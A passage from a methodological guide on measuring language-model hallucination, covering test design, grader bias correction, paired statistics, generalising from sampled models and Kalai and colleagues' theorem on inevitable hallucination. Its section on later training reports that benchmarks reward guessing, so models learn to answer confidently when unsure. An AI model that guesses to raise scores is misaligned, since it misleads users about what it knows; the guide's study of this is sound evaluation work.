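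In a *fully crossed design*, every model answers every question and every grader marks every answer, which avoids this problem. Many of the steps below also appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for independent testers by NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union.

### Choose the questions and check the answer key

The tester should first write down what the test is meant to measure, because that decides which questions to include. A test of how often models invent medical references needs questions about the medical literature on both well-known and obscure topics, since models invent more references where there is less to cite. Picking questions that one model fails puts that model at a disadvantage, as probably happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the search task of the FACTS test.

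Each question also needs a single correct answer. A draft question for AA-Omniscience asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, but many cases have. The final version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit GPT-5 and related models, because GPT-5 wrote the questions. They suggest using several models to write questions in future. They also estimated when each answer first became public, because a model can't know facts from after its training. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

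People who know the subject should check the answer key, since errors in it cause correct answers to be counted as hallucinations. After the run, they should recheck any question on which nearly all the models gave the same "wrong" answer. In Bradley's data, the key was usually wrong on such questions. Rechecking only these questions can raise scores but not lower them, so the checkers should also review a random sample of the rest.

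### Keep some questions private

Developers train models on public text, and if that text includes the test questions, a model's score will overstate its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of the original AA-Omniscience questions, which let outsiders see what kind of questions the test contained. They chose this sample so that models scored about the same on it as on the full set. Unpublished questions still reach the companies whose models answer them, so a tester should check how long each provider keeps prompts.

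A tester who tries several prompts also needs separate questions for choosing among them, because the prompt that scores best on one set does so partly by luck and will usually do less well on new questions. NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70% to 80% of the set for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. It adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. A hallucination test that needs little tuning should keep a far larger share for the final result, because reducing 1,000 questions to 250 doubles the margin of error.

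### Fix the wording and the instruction on abstaining

Every model should get the same questions and the same advice about what to do when unsure. If only one of two models got the AA-Omniscience advice against guessing, it might hallucinate less for that reason alone. Since users seldom add such advice, a tester interested in everyday use could also run the questions without it and report both results.

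AA-Omniscience also tells models to give only the answer. This makes grading easier and leaves little formatting or style for a grader to favour.

### Record the snapshot and the settings

The record should include the company that hosts the model as well as the snapshot, settings and date. NAAIMES warns that hosts may run the same model in compressed form or with a shorter input limit, which can make it perform worse. It recommends doing a small trial run and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, so that the tester can investigate any large gap before paying for the full test.

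The tester should also keep every reply and the grader's verdict on it, so that others can compare the models' errors or regrade the replies with a different grader.

### Should all models have identical settings?

With identical settings, the tester can't favour one model by tuning it more carefully, and differences in the results are easier to attribute to the models. But identical settings are often impossible. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to give 16 models the same settings for 100 programming problems. The settings included temperature and top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, but Anthropic's interface didn't accept both together, so the Claude models got only the temperature. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had four times the standard limit on reply length.

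The same setting can affect models differently. "Medium" reasoning effort may mean much more reasoning in one model family than in another, and a length limit that is high enough for one model may cut another off before it reaches an answer.

The alternative is to use each developer's recommended settings, which show how a model performs when used as intended. As NAAIMES points out, a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model can do. But developers may recommend settings that do well on tests and cost more than most users would pay.

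Artificial Analysis combines identical settings with model-specific ones. Its stated principle is to test models under identical conditions, and its standard temperature is 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models. But it uses a different temperature when a developer recommends one, and it lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows.

NAAIMES separates grading, which should be the same for every model, from the settings for producing answers, which depend on the purpose of the test. Each model's recommended settings are better for finding out which model to use, as long as the questions, the advice on abstaining and the tools are the same. Identical settings are better for studying what causes a difference between models. If possible, a tester should run some of the questions both ways. If the models rank differently under the two approaches, anyone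 who says which one hallucinates less has to name the settings.

### Decide in advance how refusals and failures count

A model can fail to answer for reasons unrelated to what it knows. A filter may block the question, the connection may fail, or the reply may reach its length limit too soon. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, answers 700 correctly and 100 wrongly, and abstains on 100. A filter blocks another 80, and 20 get no reply. The results depend on how the tester counts those last 100 questions:

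| Blocked questions and missing replies | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as abstentions | 100/300 = 33% | 10% |
| Left out | 100/200 = 50% | 11% |
| Counted as errors | 200/300 = 67% | 20% |

A tester who picks the rule after seeing the results may favour a preferred model, even without meaning to. In Churilov's study of invented packages, refusals alone changed the models' ranking. NAAIMES recommends *preregistration*, writing down and approving the plan before testing begins.

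A sensible rule for measuring hallucination rates is to count a reply as an abstention only if the model itself says it doesn't know or declines to answer. The tester can then leave out blocked questions and missing replies, and report how many there were. In a study of a product, the tester should also report a second figure that counts them all as failures, because the user got no answer. The grading instructions in the first version of AA-Omniscience put refusals, empty replies and admissions of ignorance in a single class.

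Testers should retry requests that fail for technical reasons before scoring them. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and reviews by hand any question that still fails. It doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. In GDP.pdf, where each model attempts all 100 tasks five times, it scores any remaining errors as zero, so every model's score is out of 500.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues instead dropped one problem for all 16 models after five requests to GPT-4.1 about it returned nothing. This kept the design fully crossed and changed no model's score by more than 0.72 percentage points. Dropping a problem for every model works when failures are rare and unrelated to the subject. If a filter blocked a third of one model's chemistry questions, dropping those questions for every model would leave much less chemistry in the test.

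### Repeat the runs

A model's answers vary between tries, so a single run's score depends partly on chance. Repeating the run averages out that variation but doesn't add questions to the test.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured how much repeats help. On average, a model solved a problem on all five tries or failed it on all five for about 80% of problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. They recommend running each problem two or three times and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures.

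Repeated tries can also make results look more certain than they are. Treating five tries at 99 problems as 495 separate problems made the margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for predicting results on new problems. The right method is to average each model's tries on each problem, then calculate the margin from the 99 averages.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to get stable results, unless the model will be used at that temperature. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly on 60% of tries and another on 40%. At temperature 0 it gives its more likely answer each time, so it scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The score varies less between tries, but it depends more on which questions happen to be in the test. Some variation remains because of how providers process requests.

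Studies of shared errors also need repeated runs to measure how often each model repeats its own false answers. That rate is the baseline for judging how often two models give the same false answer.

### Compare the models question by question

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Abstentions count as "not wrong" here.

| | B not wrong | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A not wrong** | 840 | 40 |
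| **A wrong** | 60 | 60 |

A gives 120 wrong answers and B gives 100, so their wrong-answer shares differ by 2 percentage points. The *standard error* estimates how much that difference would typically vary between sets of 1,000 similar questions. If the two models had answered different questions, it would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1000}} = 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which here gives −0.7 to 4.7 points. The result would be consistent with no difference at all.

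But A and B answered the same questions, and many of those were hard for both. The 60 questions that both got wrong and the 840 that neither did can't explain a difference between the models. Only the other 100 matter. Let $a$ be the share of questions that only A got wrong and $b$ the share that only B got wrong. The *paired* standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.04 - 0.02^2}{1000}} = 0.010$$

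or 1.0 point. The interval now runs from just above 0 to just under 4 points. Without pairing, the tester would need almost twice as many questions for the same precision.

Even so, the evidence that B is better is borderline. An exact test of the 60-to-40 split gives a p-value of 0.057, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. If the true difference is 2 points, a test would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This calculation is best done before the test, because it may show that the planned number of questions is too small to give a clear result.

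Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the randomness of the models' answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, illustrates the effect for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
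|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

This is consistent with the small benefit from repeats that Zhou, Wen and colleagues found, because they measured the margin of error for one model's score. Most of that margin comes from the mix of easy and hard problems, which repeats can't change. Pairing models' results on the same problems cancels much of this variation, so the randomness that repeats can reduce makes up a larger share of what remains.

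Related questions make a test less precise than it looks. If five questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. Miller compared the usual standard errors with *clustered* ones, which allow for such groups, using results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was three times as large as the usual one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. If the 1,000 questions in the example above came from 200 passages, and the difference between A and B was the same for all five questions on a passage, the standard error would be 2.2 points, which is larger than the overall difference between A and B.

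Testing more models also creates more chances for a misleading result. Five models form ten pairs, and at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, each pair of equally good models has a 5% chance of appearing to differ. When the software paper *evalci* (2026) corrected for this in a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were no longer significant. In the test by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. A ranked list should therefore include intervals for the differences, or group together models whose scores are too close to separate.

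The formulas above suit large tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such methods estimate uncertainty poorly on small, specialised tests with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints". NIST, the US standards institute, analysed the results of 22 models on three tests using a kind of regression that also estimates how hard each question is. It says this method often measures uncertainty more precisely.

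### Hide the models' names and choose a grader

Chae and colleagues found that author labels can sway a grader, so the tester should remove names from the replies, including where a model names itself. In GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives the grader the task, one answer and one requirement at a time, without naming the model that wrote the answer.

For the first version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared four possible graders with human marks. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning because it agreed with people more closely than GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen model. A smaller or cheaper model can be the better grader. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, detailed instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people to 69.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71% with the same instructions, at about a fifteenth of the cost. Such instructions help some graders more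 than others, so a check against human marks has to use the exact instructions planned for the test.

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has new questions and a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first version's grading instructions, one example accepts "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but another marks "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million. Two graders could resolve this conflict differently, which would change both accuracy and the hallucination rate. To measure the effect of the new grader alone, Artificial Analysis could have both graders mark the same stored answers.

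### Check the grader against human marks for each model

A grader that agrees with people on 90% of answers overall may still miss many of one model's errors and few of another's. It might share some of the first model's false beliefs, or that model might word its mistakes more convincingly. People should therefore mark a sample of each model's answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Two measures then describe the grader:

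- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly wrong answers that the grader flags as wrong.
- *Specificity* is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged.

The grader flags some wrong answers and also some that aren't wrong, so

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

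$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders to estimate the share of correct answers, so the two terms swap places in its version.

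Suppose a grader flagged the 120 and 100 errors in the earlier example, and human marks show that it catches A's errors more reliably than B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as wrong | 12% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Wrong answers flagged, per 1,000 | 74 | 82 |
| Wrong answers missed, per 1,000 | 8 | 35 |
| Other answers flagged by mistake, per 1,000 | 46 | 18 |
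| **True rate** | **8.2%** | **11.8%** |

B looked better because the grader missed 35 of B's errors and wrongly flagged 46 of A's answers. After the correction, A has fewer errors. If the tester had checked the grader only on A's answers and used those figures for both models, B's corrected rate would have been 5.9%, and B would have looked even better than it did before the correction.

### Limits of the correction

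The corrected figures are less certain than the raw ones because they also depend on estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If people had marked 200 answers from each model, half of them truly wrong, the corrected difference of 3.5 points would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, even with pairing. The human marks would be enough reason to doubt B's lead, but not enough to conclude that A is better.

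Most of that uncertainty comes from specificity. When few answers are wrong, many of the flags are false alarms, even if the false alarm rate is low. This gets worse as models improve. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a grader with the figures for model A would flag about 6% of its answers. The formula can also give impossible results. If the same grader flagged only 4% of a model's answers, the corrected error rate would be −1.2%.

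The number of human marks needed depends on the grader and the precision required. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the grader recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and the test is so large that it adds no uncertainty. In this case, about 200 human marks give a confidence interval just under 10 points wide, which is of little use for comparing two models that differ by 2 points. Lee and colleagues suggest marking a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how many right and wrong answers to include in the rest.

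The formula is least reliable when the grader is poor. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and dividing by a number close to 0 magnifies small errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can affect a comparison. Two graders marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma's true lead in accuracy was 4.8 points. The table gives its estimated lead in points.

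| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with the same figures for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate figures for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Human-marked sample, adjusted by the grader | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The denominator was only 0.09 for Mistral Large's marks of Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using the same figures for both models made the wrong result larger, and its confidence interval still excluded zero. Using separate figures removed the false confidence but made the intervals about 100 points wide.

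The last method in the table, *PPI++*, starts from the human marks on a sample of each model's answers. It adjusts them by how far the grader's marks on the full test differ from its marks on the sample, and gives the grader less weight if its marks are poor. PPI++ put the right model ahead but greatly overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim if these rates are low or differ much between models.

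A comparison between models can be wrong even when the figures for the grader are good. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the graders marked them. Yet correcting the scores with the same grader figures for both models put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

All of these methods treat the human marks as correct. If the people who mark the sample also miss an invented reference because it looks plausible, the grader will seem more sensitive than it is, and the corrected rate will be too low. Looking up references, package names and other things that a database can confirm is safer than asking people or a model to judge them.

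## How many models, and which controls, does a claim about a whole class need?

A fully crossed test shows how a handful of models compare on one task. A claim about language models in general also covers models that nobody tested, including some that don't exist yet. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* introduces the problem with a joke about three scientists who see a black sheep from a train in Scotland. The astronomer concludes that Scottish sheep are black, the physicist concludes that some of them are, and the mathematician concludes only that Scotland has a sheep that is black on one side.

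People make four different claims about a failure in language models:

1. Some model fails this way.
2. Most models do.
3. All models do.
4. Models fail this way more often than people or other software.

One well-checked case is enough to show that some model fails. Linardon and colleagues showed this for invented references when they found citations in a model's output that they couldn't trace. A claim that most models fail requires a sample of models and evidence that more than half of the untested ones would fail too. Proving that all models fail requires testing every model in the class, though one model that doesn't fail can refute the claim. A claim that compares models with people also needs a group of people who do the same task.

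Each claim also needs to specify which models it covers and what rate counts as failing. Almost any model will invent a package name if it gets enough prompts, so "all models invent package names" conveys almost no information. Someone could refute "all leading models invent more than 3% of the package names they give." In the Thai law test *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations. If its true rate were one in a thousand and its errors were independent, the chance of this result would have been 0.2%. This one model therefore refutes the claim that all models invent at least one statute citation in a thousand.

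### Models as a sample

One way to support a claim about untested models is to treat the tested ones as a sample, as a pollster treats voters. Psychologists have argued for 50 years about a similar problem with words, which Herbert Clark described in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose a researcher tests many people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. The usual analysis allows for differences between people but treats those 40 words as if they were the whole language. Yarkoni points out that one such set of words may show a significant advantage for nouns and another set an advantage for verbs.

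The analysis treats words as a *fixed effect* when they should be a *random effect*. Yarkoni calls a factor fixed if changing it would change the research question, and random if a researcher could swap its members for others of the same kind and still be studying the same thing. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that treating a random factor as fixed could, in extreme cases, make false positives at least ten times as common as intended.

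Yarkoni's main example is a study of eyewitness memory. More than 2,000 people at 31 sites watched a video of a crime, and those who then described the culprit were worse at picking him out later. Everyone watched the same video, so the study couldn't show whether the effect would occur with another one, though the researchers called it robust. When Yarkoni reanalysed the data assuming that the effect varies a little between videos, by less than it varied between sites, the 95% interval for the effect included zero.

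A study that puts 10,000 questions to GPT-4o has a sample of only one when the claim is about language models in general. *Independence and generalizability in linguistics* (Winter and Grice, 2021) gives a smaller example of the problem, in which 28 measurements from four people are a sample of four when the claim is about people.

The same reasoning weakens the contrast that Spracklen and colleagues found in 2024 between commercial and open models. Their commercial average comes from only three models, all from OpenAI, so the study's 576,000 code samples make the gap look more certain than it is. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes a similar point about brain-scan studies, noting that few researchers would trust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many use equally small sets of test materials.

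### When the tested models are the whole subject

A study can reasonably cover only the products it tested. A hospital choosing between three chatbots needs to know only how those three perform. Winter and Grice similarly allow a researcher comparing Chinese and Korean learners of English to treat language as fixed, provided that the conclusions are limited to those two groups. A study makes a mistake if it analyses the data as if the tested models were the whole subject and then draws a conclusion about language models in general.

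*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, objects that researchers can't define the full range of cases to which a psychological concept applies. The objection is at least as strong for language models. The class might include every modified copy uploaded by anyone, or only the dozen models that most people use. Researchers don't choose test models at random, and they can't sample next year's models. The intervals below are best cases because they assume random sampling from a class of similar models.

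The difficulty largely disappears when a claim covers only a short list of products, such as the ten most used chatbots in a given month, because a researcher can test them all.

### How much depends on the model, and how much on the question?

The number of models a study needs depends on how much they differ. In a fully crossed test, the score $y$ of model $m$ on question $i$ splits into parts:

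$$y_{mi} = \mu + a_m + b_i + c_{mi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model lies above or below it, and $b_i$ is the same for the question. The remainder, $c_{mi}$, is the *interaction*. It contains whatever is specific to this model on this question, such as a fact that one model knows, and random noise.

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, such as writing a story from a fact sheet or solving a problem with a short list of tools. They used fixed rules rather than a model to score each reply for imagination and for content that the prompt didn't support. Of the 6,320 pairings of model and task, 6,229 produced a usable reply.

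They publish the split for imagination only. For hallucination they give two measures of how reliable a model's average over 80 tasks is. The first, 0.765, describes comparisons between models on the same tasks, and the second, 0.663, allows for a new set of tasks:

$$0.765 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mi}/80} \qquad 0.663 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + (\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mi})/80}$$

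The symbols $\sigma^2_m$, $\sigma^2_i$ and $\sigma^2_{mi}$ are the variances of the three parts. Solving the two equations gives the right-hand column below.

| Source of variation in a single score | Imagination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.4% | about 2% |
| Task | 74.5% | about 39% |
| Interaction and noise | about 25% | about 59% |

Models can still differ in how often they hallucinate despite their small share of the variation, because that share describes single replies, and averaging over 80 tasks removes most of the other variation. Using eight different kinds of task probably raised the tasks' share. The large remainder for hallucination suggests that which tasks make a model hallucinate depends a good deal on the model. We don't know how much of the remainder is noise, because each model did each task only once. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages,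 left out its most detailed interaction for this reason. Separating noise from the interaction between model and task requires running each question at least twice on each model.

These shares show how to spend a fixed budget. With $M$ models and $I$ questions, the variance of the estimated average for the whole class is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{M I}$$

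Suppose a tester can afford 400 replies and the hallucination figures above apply:

| Design | Margin of error, compared with the second row |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 400 questions | 54% wider |
| 5 models, 80 questions | – |
| 20 models, 20 questions | 41% wider |

Testing five models gives a smaller margin of error than testing one, although differences between models account for only about 2% of the variation. Even with unlimited questions, testing one model would leave a margin 47% wider than testing five. The twenty-model design also does badly, because its 20 questions are too few to represent the task.

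An average can also hide models that behave in opposite ways. *DEPART* examined whether models do worse in languages whose words they split into many tokens. The average effect was close to zero because the effects in different models went in opposite directions and cancelled out. A claim that this splitting doesn't affect language models' performance would have been wrong for several of them.

Leaving a source of variation out of the analysis can change the result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that an earlier draft omitted the differences between individual questions, and its two methods of ranking models disagreed. Once the analysis included those differences, the methods disagreed on only one borderline pair, which had a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

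### From five models to the next one

The package test that Churilov repeated in 2026 gives a simple example. Its five models invented 3.63%, 4.09%, 4.77%, 4.80% and 5.02% of the package names they mentioned. The mean is 4.46% and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.58 points. With $n = 5$ models, the 95% interval for the mean of all similar models is

$$4.46 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 4.46 \pm 0.72$$

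The factor 2.776 comes from the t-distribution. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. A single new model could lie well away from the mean, so its interval has to include the full spread between models:

$$4.46 \pm 2.776 \times s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} = 4.46 \pm 1.77$$

| What the claim is about | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The average of these five models | about 4.3% to 4.6% |
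| The average of all similar models | about 3.7% to 5.2% |
| One new model of the same kind | about 2.7% to 6.2% |

The narrowest interval reflects only the number of package names, roughly 28,000 per model. If a paper reported it with a claim about "language models", the interval would be about seven times too narrow for the class average and about sixteen times too narrow for the next model. More prompts would narrow only the interval in the first row. Testing more models would keep narrowing the second, but the third would never get much narrower than about 2.3 points, because models differ from one another.

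Whether these intervals hold for another model depends heavily on how similar it is to the five tested, which were all leading or near-leading models of their time. The small DeepSeek model invented 35.6% of its Python package names in another test, a rate far outside even the widest interval.

### If five out of five models fail

Many studies report only that every model they tested had the failure. Let $q$ be the share of the class that has it. The chance that five randomly chosen models all have it is $q^5$. This stays above 5% as long as $q$ is at least

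$$0.05^{1/5} = 0.55$$

Five failures out of five are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a class in which 45% of models are free of the failure. Larger samples lower this limit slowly:

| Models tested, all of which fail | Share of the class that could still be free of the failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Topaz and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested invented biomedical references. The row for 26 would apply to this result if they had drawn the models independently. Five failures among five models are just enough to support a claim about "most" models. If some of the tested models don't fail, the claim needs 9 failures out of 10, or 15 out of 20.

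The limit is lower for a small class. If only ten models exist and five randomly chosen ones all fail, then at the same level of confidence, at most three of the other five could be free of the failure.

### Why relatives count for less

Models from one family share training data and methods, so a second member adds less information than a model from another family. Two of Churilov's five models were Claude models. If Claude models always failed or passed together, the sample would contain only four independent cases. The share of models that could be free of the failure would then rise from 45% to 53%, and the result would no longer support a claim about most models.

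The formula for the effective number of votes in a panel of graders also gives the effect on averages, if each model is treated as a grader. Tang and colleagues' 79 models came from 18 providers, but OpenAI supplied 18 of the models and xAI, Google and Alibaba supplied nine each. If scores correlate at 0.5 between models from the same provider and not at all between providers, the average over all 79 is only as precise as an average over about 16 unrelated models.

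Tang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on any one provider by removing one provider at a time. Under one of their three scoring methods, six links between a kind of imagination and a kind of hallucination had passed every statistical test, but removing a single provider could leave just one of the six. Under the other two methods, at least 70% of the links survived every removal. Any study with many models can easily run this check, and a result that depends on one provider doesn't yet support a claim about the whole class.

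The statistical analysis can also account for model family directly. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, gives each family its own starting accuracy and its own benefit from model size, and notes that confidence intervals are too narrow otherwise. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses separate terms for family, model and variant. Such analyses still need several families, since two can't give a useful estimate of how much families vary.

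### An argument from how models are built

A sample can't include future models. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), another reply to Yarkoni, argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what the cases have in common. For language models, this would mean deriving the failure from how developers build them.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known argument of this kind for hallucination. Their bound for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, is a special case of a theorem that links writing true statements to recognising them.

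Let $V$ be a set of valid statements and $E$ a set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains no errors. Any language model can serve as a crude truth detector: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, and rejects it otherwise. Now test the detector on a mixture. Half are valid statements, as common as they are in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. If $err_{iiv}$ is the share that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the text that the model itself writes is at least

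$$err \;\ge\; 2 \cdot err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

As before, $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Here it is the gap between the total probability of the accepted statements and their frequency in the training text. The proof covers the detector's two kinds of mistake one at a time.

- *It accepts errors.* Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$. If the detector accepts 10% of all the errors, the model must write those errors more than 10% of the time.
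- *It rejects valid statements.* Suppose the rejected ones make up 10% of the training text. A calibrated model then gives 10% of its probability to statements that the detector rejects. Valid statements can take up only a little of this, at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

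Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone missing from the training text. Nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A detector that accepts every date misjudges all the wrong dates, one that rejects every date misjudges the right one, and anything in between does no better, so any detector is wrong about half the time. If 20% of questions concern such people, $err_{iiv}$ is at least about 10%, and the model gets at least about 20% of the questions wrong.

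Kalai and colleagues estimate how many people are missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday statements in the training text concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of new questions will concern people the text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about this share, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for all models.

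The theorem also covers models that are too simple for a task. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. After "out of", its prediction is the same whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Every trigram model gets at least half of such pairs wrong. This is a claim about a whole class of models, and proving it required no tests.

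### Why later training may not remove the guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that most tests reward guessing, a claim about what happens after pretraining. Of the ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth might give some.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence target $t$ in the question and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is $c$ then has an expected score of

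$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 50%, an error costs one point. With a target of 90%, it costs nine, and a model that is 80% sure should abstain. Testers can also use such targets to check a model, by raising $t$ and seeing whether it abstains more.

This account gives a reason to expect guessing from many developers' models, since they compete on the same tests. It doesn't show how much of the guessing the tests cause. Measuring that would require training copies of one base model under different scoring rules. Developers can clearly still produce models that differ widely in how often they guess, since Claude models abstained far more often than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, although all faced the same public leaderboards.

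### Objections to the theorem

Kalai and colleagues state the largest limitation themselves, which is that hallucination is inevitable only for *base models*, those that have had only pretraining. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because such a program is badly calibrated, so $\delta$ is large and the lower bound is too low to imply any errors. Later training can also make a language model less calibrated. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. So the theorem can't support the claim that all chatbots hallucinate, and a product that abstains or looks up its answers can do better than the bound for its base model.

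The bound is also hard to calculate for a real product. The calculation requires the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, and outsiders seldom have that text. The theorem also assumes that each fact has one fixed wording. Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make more errors when facts have several wordings or the training text contains mistakes, but the formula doesn't measure how many more.

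The definition of a hallucination can also be odd. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines truth only by the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. The 2025 theorem partly answers this objection, since it separates valid statements from errors and doesn't require every valid statement to appear in the training text.

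The theorem is strongest as a prediction about patterns of error. It implies that base models from any developer should err more on facts that their training text seldom mentions, which fits the higher rates of invented references on little-studied topics. The error rate of a particular product still has to be measured.

### Controls

A control is an extra comparison that would give a different result if some other explanation were true. Six controls are useful for claims about language models.

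- *A sibling model*, from the same family, shows whether the failure depends on a model's size or later training. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten tries, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. Three families had failed, which might have suggested that language models can't count letters. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, spelled the word out and found the single D.
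- *A model from another family* shows whether the cause lies in one developer's data or methods. One is enough to show that the failure isn't unique to a family, while a claim about most models needs several.
- *An older snapshot* shows whether the failure is new. The tester should run it again under the current procedure, because an old published score may reflect a different way of counting, as with the package studies of 2024 and 2026.
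- *An open-weight model*, one that anyone can download, helps to rule out hidden filters, instructions and routing, because the tester controls everything around it. This works only if the tester runs the downloaded files, which Churilov did not do for DeepSeek V3.2.
- *A human group* shows whether the questions are simply hard or unclear. People need the same questions, time limits and access to search. For a claim about other software, the equivalent is an existing program that does the same job, such as a library catalogue for finding references.
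- *Items on which no failure is expected* show whether the measurement itself produces failures. For factual questions, these could be famous facts such as Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong.

Churilov's package study shows why the last control matters. Testing the method first on a few hundred lines of code known to be correct would have revealed that it mistook some import statements for invented packages. Another check found that none of the supposedly invented packages was a module built into Python or Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

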